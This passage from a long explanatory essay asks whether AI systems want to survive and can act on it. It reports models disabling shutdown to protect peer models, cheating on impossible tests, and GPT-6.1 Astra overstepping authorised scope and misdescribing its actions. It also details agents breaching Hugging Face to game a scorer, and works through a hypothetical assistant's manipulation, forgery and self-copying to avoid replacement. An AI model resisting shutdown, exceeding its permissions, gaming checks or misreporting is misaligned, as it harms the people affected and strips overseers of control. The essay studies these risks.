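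This is good evidence that the emotion came from human text. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything, but they reject the idea that its emotions don't matter because they are "just" role-play. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so if desperation led that character to threaten an executive, a real person would receive the threat.

Researchers could test where the urge to stay on comes from by training two models on the same text, with stories of people or machines fighting for their lives removed from one model's copy. If only the model trained on the full text turned to blackmail, imitation would be the likely cause. Such a test would be very expensive, and a theme as common as survival would be hard to remove completely.

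### Saving a colleague

In spring 2026, Dawn Song's team at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested models in situations where another model was due for shutdown. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of friendly dealings with the other model. Self-preservation as a means to an end cannot explain why a model would protect a different model. Song told Fortune that her prompts contained nothing about the importance of completing a task, so the DeepMind team's explanation for scheming does not apply either.

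According to a second article, in Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect those they love and sometimes strangers. Alternatively, the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion would probably also come partly from training, since developers reward models for being considerate.

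Changing which system is at risk could distinguish loyalty from a dislike of switching things off. If the model protected a spreadsheet program with the same record of useful service, its behaviour would look more like the dislike. If it protected a friendly model but let a rude one be shut down, that would look much more like human friendship, and more like something learned from stories. Neither result would make the behaviour safe. An operator who orders a shutdown needs it to happen whatever the model's reason for interfering, and a machine that protects other systems could be harder to control than one that protects only itself.

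### Five hundred outcomes

If models had desires of their own, we would expect their choices to be consistent across a wide range of questions, not just in single episodes of blackmail or sabotage. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured the first option.

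They then looked for a scale on which the answers made sense. In their statistical model each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how unsteady the preference is. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap into a probability. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.5, a new kettle has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The gap is 1 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers reproduced the answers well, there would be no consistent preferences to find.

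The fit improved steadily with model size. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring the parrot to the kettle, the kettle to a lamp and the lamp to the parrot, in less than 1% of cases. Larger models also valued intermediate situations according to how likely they were to lead to good outcomes. This effect vanished when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with absurd ones, which suggests that the models were working out consequences and not just reacting to pleasant words. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

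Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers used the curve U = a ln N + b to estimate how much a model's utility U rose with the number N of something. If a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 0 for American lives and 2.3 for Japanese ones, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. GPT-4o might deny having any such preference if asked directly.

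Other results relate more directly to survival and power. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in future, and they rated a reversal worse the more they cared about the preference. This resembles the goal preservation on Bostrom's list, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that models resist attempts to change them.

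However, consistent answers are not enough to show that a model wants anything. A historian answering as Napoleon would rank 500 outcomes very consistently without sharing Napoleon's desires. Nearly all of the evidence comes from answers about imaginary situations, in which the model loses nothing whichever option it picks. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different large models grow more alike, and they suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text, which points towards imitation. They draw the stronger conclusion that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense. They could support it better by showing that a model gives up something it was asked to achieve in order to satisfy a preference nobody mentioned.

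### What the later training adds

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a comparison that helps to separate imitation from training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. It strongly preferred being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and putting data into tables ranked between the two. The emotion vectors also influenced these preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score, a rating also used in chess, by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, that increase would turn an even choice into one the activity wins about 77% of the time.

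They then gave the same choices to the base model, which had learned from text but had not yet had the later training. Its preferences were largely the same, which suggests that most of the trained model's stated preferences came from human text. The later training seems mainly to have made the model like harmful and unsafe activities less.

The researchers asked the base model and the trained model how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic might withdraw them from service. The base model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The trained model called obsolescence unsettling. This is one prompt, and both answers are only words, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of shutdown came from human stories and developers' training only removed it.

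Training can also affect how hard a model pushes to finish a job. The same team gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. Across seven tasks, raising the desperate vector's strength from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated with no sign of desperation in anything it wrote, so a supervisor reading its reasoning would have seen only a calm description of the shortcut.

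Developers met a similar problem outside these experiments later in 2026. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. At the end of that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI rated it more deceptive than its predecessor.

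These reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra as pursuing its users' tasks too hard. None describes it as trying to save itself. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, which suggests that training contributed to the behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

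A simple calculation shows how one reward could produce both problems. Suppose a finished task earns 1. If the model stops to ask permission, it finishes 60% of the time, because some users refuse or don't reply. If it goes ahead without asking, it finishes 95% of the time, but it pays a penalty c if somebody notices, which happens with probability d. Going ahead is the better policy if

0.95 − dc > 0.6, or dc < 0.35.

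If people notice one violation in ten, any penalty below 3.5 is too small to discourage violations. The model can also lower the chance that people notice a violation by leaving it out of its report, so the same reward encourages it to overstep and to mislead people.

OpenAI had not yet found the cause when it announced the decision, so this is only a likely explanation. The company's plan might test it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If that removed the problem, the cause would probably be the earlier rewards and not the training text. A cleaner experiment would train two copies that differed only in whether they were rewarded for stopping to ask.

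Unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behavior in this family of models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

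OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), the safety document for the two models it released next, was only partly reassuring. According to the main findings quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Thezvi thinks a similar score means that developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

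### When the model notices the test

The blackmail figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from an early version of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues could not use the final version because it recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anybody. The final version might also behave well in a real office, or it might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. The quoted findings on GPT-6.2 Astra include more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its written reasoning.

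A model that notices a test may also behave worse than it would in real use. It may treat the shutdown warning in a maths exercise as part of the puzzle and look for a way round it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, which reports on an article OpenAI published in December 2026, describes some evidence for this. Models that reasoned more about how they were being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with other AI agents that search for bad behaviour. These agents can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

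A convincing test for a desire to survive would therefore have to look like ordinary work. Researchers could give a model several weeks of dull office jobs and mention its coming replacement once, in a long email about parking. They would leave out the affair, the seven-minute deadline and any instruction to pursue a goal at all costs. If the model neglected its work to stay in service, and tried another way when the first one failed, its behaviour would be hard to explain as following the prompt or imitating a thriller. Repeating the experiment on the base model, and on copies trained with different rewards, would help to show whether the desire came from human writing or from later training.

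## What does a system need in order to act on a desire?

Even if a test of that kind showed that a model really wanted to stay in service, the model might be unable to act on that desire. Researchers have tried to list what it would need.

### Intelligence, affordances and goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is the drive to pursue some outcomes rather than others. In the brain-like machine that Byrnes describes, the cortex-like learner would supply most of the intelligence and the Steering Subsystem would be the source of the goals. The affordances would depend on what people connected the machine to.

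Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that only estimates probabilities does not. Suppose such a program examines photographs of moles, and a certain mole has a 40% chance of being cancerous. If the training gives equal weight to cancerous and harmless moles, the program's best answer is 40%. If the designers make each cancerous mole count twice, its best answer becomes

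(2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.57

and by this definition it now has a preference. The action account of desire sets a higher standard. If the doctor ignores the program's answer, it won't look for another way to get the mole removed.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They credit this idea to Krueger (2024), an invited talk at a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents.

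According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark has a similar rule with three different parts: intelligence in a particular domain, generality and autonomy. He thinks people can control a system that has only one or two of them, such as a self-driving car or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In rules like these, "safe" means only that the system isn't expected to take over, so a self-driving car can count as safe even though it could kill a pedestrian.

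Krueger's three pairs differ in how safe they are. A system with goals and affordances but little intelligence, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, is usually easy to stop. A system with intelligence and affordances but no goals is less safe, because somebody can give it a goal. Bengio and colleagues do not count a language model as goal-directed if it has only learned to predict text, but they note that a prompt can give it a goal. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened.

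Bengio and colleagues give a person with locked-in syndrome as an example of intelligence and goals without affordances, and say that such a person cannot affect the world at all. That is true only of the most complete form. Many people with the syndrome can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a bestselling memoir by blinking one eyelid. He needed an assistant to recite the alphabet and write down the letters he chose.

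### An assistant that wants to keep its place

Suppose an AI office assistant that manages a company's diaries and drafts its letters learns that a newer system will replace it in ten weeks, and it wants to keep its job. Since it will lose the job if it does nothing, even a poor plan is worth trying, as it was for the coffee robot when somebody was certain to switch it off.

At first the assistant can only exchange text with Ruth, the office manager. It might tell her that the newer system loses appointments, or that the change will cost her a week's work. It needs Ruth's cooperation for everything, and she may need her boss's. Suppose it has a 2% chance each working day of talking her into asking for a delay. Over 50 working days, its chance of succeeding at least once would be

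1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, whatever came before. In practice, Ruth would probably get tired of the subject or become suspicious, so the tenth warning about lost appointments would be less likely to work than the first.

The assistant's words are an actuator in the same sense as a thermostat's signal, which heats a room by turning on a boiler. Ruth is much less reliable than a boiler, because she can refuse, ask a colleague or report the conversation. But she can also do more than a boiler, because she has passwords, keys to the building and a signature that the bank accepts. The assistant can use all of these to the extent that it can persuade her.

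Bengio and colleagues say that even a system in a sealed test environment has some affordances if it can communicate with its operators. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2002 played the part of an imprisoned AI in typed conversations. He reported that two volunteers who had expected to keep him locked up agreed to let him out. He didn't publish the conversations, and the volunteers had little to lose, so this is weak evidence of how a manager whose job is at stake would respond.

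A system can use words this way only if it has some choice about which words to produce. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that outputs the probability that a statement is true. If training worked perfectly, each question would have one correct answer. Suppose the newer office system has a 3% chance of losing an appointment. A Scientist AI would have to answer 3%, even if answering 30% would have kept it in service. Honest forecasts can still change events, as when an election forecast influences voters. To address this, the researchers propose asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect.

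Now give the office assistant an email account. It no longer depends on Ruth in particular, since it can write to her boss, her colleagues or the company that sells the newer system. But every new contact is also somebody who might report it. Suppose it writes to one person at a time, and that each has a 2% chance of helping, a 5% chance of reporting it and a 93% chance of ignoring the message. If it continues until somebody helps or reports it, the chance that help comes first is

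2 / (2 + 5) = 0.29

Contacting more people would hardly change this figure, but better persuasion and concealment would. If each person had a 10% chance of helping the system and a 1% chance of reporting it, the figure would be 91%.

People can also cooperate without knowing it. The assistant could write to the supplier in Ruth's name to cancel the order. It would then need only a sales clerk to process the cancellation as usual.

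With the ability to run programs, the assistant could alter the results of the trial that compares it with the newer system. It would need no help, but it would need the results to go unchecked. With a budget of £2,000 a month, it could also hire a freelancer to write bad reviews of the newer system, without telling the freelancer who the client is. Bengio and colleagues mention paying individuals and companies, covertly influencing leaders and hacking critical infrastructure as ways for a rogue AI to increase its power while it still depends on human labour.

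Escaping to another computer would be harder. Office assistants commonly run on their developer's machines, so this one would first have to get the files that contain its own network. If a suitable rented computer cost £2 an hour, running one copy would cost £1,440 for a 30-day month, and the hosting company would have to take the money without asking questions. The copy would also no longer be working for the office. That may not matter if the assistant wants to go on existing, but if it wants to run this office, a copy on a rented computer is useful only for regaining access. Bengio (2025) points out in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that an agent with a goal beyond its own survival can benefit from copies even if it disappears itself, because they will continue to pursue that goal.

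A robot body would add little to the assistant's power to act. The assistant could lock the server room and stand in front of the door, but Ruth could call the police or have somebody cut the power. The robot would also need a technician whenever a joint wore out. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organisation could now do all their work remotely, so restricting an AI to the internet limits it less than it seems to.

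Bodies matter much more to a system that wants to do without people altogether. One robot in an office would be far from enough. The system would need machines that could run power stations, mine metals and make chips, including the chips for more machines. Until it had them, it would depend on thousands of people to do that work.

### What would extinction take?

In a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked what an AI would need in order to kill every human. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes the three scenarios they studied.

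The first was nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

A pandemic was more plausible, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves.

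In the third scenario, an AI heats the planet with industrial gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles.

The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four requirements to succeed at any of this. It would need human extinction as an objective. It would have to control the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human support, because some people would survive the first disaster and it would have to hunt them down after society had collapsed.

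These requirements make extinction look difficult, especially because they must all be met at once for a long time. Secret factories producing ten megatons of the gases a year would need 30 years to make 300 megatons. Throughout those years, the gases in the atmosphere would have to go unnoticed by anyone who could intervene.

The requirement of an objective is the least convincing. Bengio and colleagues point out that people are now causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to. An AI could similarly produce a dangerous gas as a by-product of something else it wanted. Vermeer says that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. This is easy to believe about infecting every isolated village, but harder to believe about the gases, which would warm the planet whatever the AI wanted. People would try to stop the factories, so the AI would need a reason to resist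 them, but wanting what the factories made would be enough.

The study also covers only known threats. A much more intelligent system might find others, but nobody can estimate how many people would survive an unknown weapon.

### Losing control takes less

If the office assistant forges an email that cancels its replacement, and Ruth discovers this a month later, the assistant has overruled the company for a month without meeting any of RAND's requirements for extinction. People who worry about AI often object to extinction as a test because humans could lose control of their future long before anyone could kill them all.

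Conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they conquer. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' around 9 million inhabitants, and the Dutch army surrendered. But the Germans could threaten to bomb other cities and had an army ready to occupy the country, so the example gives no reason to think that a takeover could succeed with modest means, even if it required few deaths.

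In slides for a talk, Bengio gives two conditions under which humans might lose to an AI that resisted being turned off. Either it could control people, for example through persuasion or a dictatorship, or it could use robots to survive without them. RAND's list requires versions of both, because the team was asking about extinction. An AI that controlled a government could rely on people to run the power stations, so it would have a reason to keep them alive. Bengio fears that an AI would then see getting rid of humanity as its best option, but this follows more clearly from the second condition than from the first.

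An AI that could do neither might make a deal with people. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a predator that needs its prey too much to hunt it to extinction. They expect such a deal to last only until the AI can take over. If they are right, an AI could cooperate usefully for years because it lacks the power to take over, so its cooperation could be weak evidence of what it wants.

Hawkins is most worried by self-replication. His engineered virus cannot persuade anyone or build a robot, but it makes copies of itself, so destroying one particle achieves nothing. Copying could give software a similar advantage. Suppose engineers have a 95% chance of finding and deleting any one copy of a program. If there are 20 copies and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

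1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

and the survivor can copy itself again. The true figure would probably be lower, because finding one copy usually helps people to find the others. The program also needs computers to run on, much as a virus needs cells, and a large model needs expensive ones.

Self-replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for loss of control. A single system that firmly controlled a government could do without it, and a thousand copies of a harmless program would still be harmless. Self-replication matters because it can make a mistake permanent, since people can no longer end the problem by shutting down one machine.

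### Is danger desire multiplied by means?

In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that the harm he fears most requires both an intention to harm and the capability to do it. This suggests a simple formula:

danger = desire × means

Multiplying a system's desire by its means gives the right answer for a caged tiger or a parked bulldozer, because one factor is zero and so is the danger. In a capable agent, however, the two factors are not independent, so halving its means would not halve the danger, even though the formula implies it would.

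A desire can lead a system to acquire more means of acting on it. Suppose two assistants each control £1,000, and only one has a goal that more money would serve. If that assistant can increase its money by 20% a month, it will have about £6,200 after ten months, while the other will still have £1,000. An inspection on the first day would have found no difference in their means, so inspections should cover what a system could acquire as well as what it already has.

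Affordances can also increase intelligence. Chai and Railton argue that acting is a way of learning, because every action tests an expectation. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its developers argued that its play improved as they removed human input. An assistant with an email account can learn in the same way. If it tries two versions of a request on 500 people each, it will learn much more about persuasion than an assistant that has only talked to Ruth.

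What a system can do may also influence what it wants. If an outcome would benefit a machine, a better chance of success can give the machine a reason to pursue it. Its abilities may also affect how it understands values. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, argues that an AGI agent's values will emerge as it learns from a complex environment, and may keep changing. Because what such an agent could do would be so different from what we can do, the paper adds, it would typically lack a common framework with people for agreeing on values. For example, a system that could pause, copy and restore itself might have no concept quite like death. If it promised not to kill anyone, people would want to be sure that it meant the same thing by "kill" as they did.

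These connections make the formula a poor guide to the future, though it may still describe a single moment quite well. An assistant that can only exchange text with Ruth is less dangerous today than one with a bank account, but the formula cannot be used to predict whether the first assistant will have a bank account by next month.

### Harm without desire

A system that wants nothing can still be dangerous, although the formula implies otherwise. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately in a 2018 study. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often included one when photographing malignant lesions. The network had no desire to mislead anybody, but a patient whose cancer was photographed without a ruler could have died.

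Mitchell's essay says that language models have no self-generated desires or motivations, but she thinks a system with access to somebody's bank account could still do great harm while only playing a role. Suppose Ruth is preparing a course on fraud and asks an AI assistant to play a crooked clerk, forgetting that its payment tool is connected to the company's real account. The assistant does what a crooked clerk would do and enters a £40,000 payment to a fake supplier, and the bank sends the money. Neither Ruth nor the bank wanted this, and the assistant may not have had any desire for it that would outlast the exercise.

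The desire can also come from a user. If one in 100,000 people would give a system a seriously harmful goal, 10 million users would include 100 such people. A safe design for the system's own goals would not stop them unless it also led the system to refuse their requests. Bengio is particularly worried about people who want humanity to disappear and might instruct a powerful AI to bring that about.

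Bengio doubts that anyone will stop AI from becoming more capable, so he concentrates on building systems without harmful intentions. Vermeer supports research on AI safety, but also recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse chemicals and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the desire for destruction came from a machine or a person. They would do little for Ruth's company, which needs a limit on payments.

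Whether a system has a desire still matters, because it affects what happens after the first failure. Suppose the assistant pays ten wrong invoices a year, at £500 each, and has a 1% chance each year of deliberately emptying a £50,000 account. The expected cost is £5,000 a year from mistakes and only £500 from theft, so the company would do better to improve its accounting than to study the assistant's motives. But if the assistant could reach £10 million, the expected cost of theft would rise to £100,000 a year, while each wrong invoice might still cost £500.

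If the bank blocks the crooked clerk's payment, the exercise may end there, but a system that really wanted the money would try another bank. Bengio says a small error might kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period. Desire therefore matters most for harms that require many steps and that people would try to prevent, as in all three of RAND's scenarios. Hawkins's virus is a partial exception because it makes so many copies, some slightly different, that one may get past an obstacle without any plan.

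## How much capacity to act do AI systems have now?

The office assistant had ten weeks to save its job. A real system in its position would need to finish long tasks without help. The best-known measurements of this ability come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

### Long tasks

METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then gives AI systems the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system should complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which we can write as

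P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The system then has a 50% chance of finishing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of finishing one that takes a person about 70 minutes. To have a 99% chance, it would need a task that a person can do in 20 seconds. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.)

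These values roughly fit Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file, gives this model a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had horizons of 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. The 50% horizon about doubled in two months, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figure matters more for a system with a secret plan, because a single failure might expose the plan.

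The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can keep running. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires are new to each project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. Success rates near a system's 50% horizon vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

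In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks to estimate that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

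Shorter horizons are also less exact than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. We can therefore trust the trend more than any particular horizon estimate.

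*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

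In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in ordinary research. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google employ AI internally, where the work is messier and the horizons are far shorter. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic.

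Poor judgement would handicap the office assistant, which has to notice when Ruth becomes suspicious. It matters less when breaking into a computer, because the result of each attempt is immediately clear. Developers can also reward success automatically in such tasks, which is where reinforcement learning has helped most. So the skills that improve fastest may include those most useful for gaining further access.

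### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of computer security tests called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone on an isolated computer with no internet access. Some had enough computing budget to run for days.

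Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites the test designers' estimate that the flaw is no use in 30–40% of the tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 later made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

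The agents could install software through a shared internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used that service to leave a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave one another assignments and developed rules for vetoing or pausing a plan.

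Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them began looking for a way to deceive the scorer. Some thought Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and data, might have records of earlier test runs that could provide clues.

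On 10 July, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning, an agent got into one of the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents eventually took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

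The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the test had no check on how they obtained the flag. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had already had for days.

### What did the agents want?

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in logins or shared infrastructure more generally. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

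Earlier accounts put more emphasis on the agents' search for answers. In July, Fortune reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. In August, OpenAI still named looking up solutions as a primary cause, though it also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

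Yann LeCun's claim that the agents had done exactly what people asked does not fit this evidence. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One acknowledged this in its written reasoning but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When one route failed, the agents tried others, sometimes for days. By the action account, this is good evidence of a desire to pass the test, and the desire was stronger than the instructions meant to limit it.

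OpenAI traces much of this to training. In a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of tools became more common, and rewards then reinforced them. OpenAI also trains some agents to work together, and believes this habit spread to settings where it had forbidden communication. If so, the agents had learned roughly the goal "get a high score, and help other agents", which resembles the goal misgeneralisation in the maze with too many keys.

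Bostrom's argument predicts part of the agents' behaviour. They sought logins and wider access that might be useful for many purposes, often with no clear idea of how these would help. But they showed surprisingly little concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs but might give the others information about the scorer. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway because it had seen a flag by illegitimate means.

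An agent that only wanted to pass its own task would have had no reason to help the others after that. METR found many agents that shared discoveries even though doing so put them at some disadvantage, and their reasoning mentioned "peers" and "the collective". Agents in Song's tests showed similar loyalty when they protected other models from shutdown, but in July the loyalty made a much larger attack possible.

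Some agents held back. One refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the message board for permission. It obeyed when a fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. But agents rarely acted on such scruples. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

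This evidence about motive is unusually rich but has gaps. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and had to agree to the questions. According to Fortune, they examined only the days from 7 to 13 July. They could not question the research model itself. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

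### Given and taken

Some of the agents' means came from OpenAI, and the agents obtained others for themselves.

| Means | What OpenAI gave the agents | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | isolated computers, some with budgets for days of work | control of a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company |
| Software | a shared login for installing packages | administrator rights over the service that supplied them |
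| Communication | none between agents on separate tasks | a message board for about 1,200 agents |
| Internet | none | wide access |
| Other companies' systems | none | entry to Hugging Face's servers, private code and production logins |

An inspector who looked only at the middle column would have thought the agents could do very little. Almost everything in the last column came from permission to install software. The first message board of this kind appeared in May, during training. According to the technical report, the agents built it with the shared login and did not need to exploit any flaw. OpenAI had granted this access without realising that agents could use it to talk to each other.

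The agents also benefited from other people's carelessness. They found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. They had no right to use these logins, but finding exposed logins takes much less skill than breaking through security protections.

People had chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the software service offline on 5 July after the agents overloaded it, then repaired and replaced it and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

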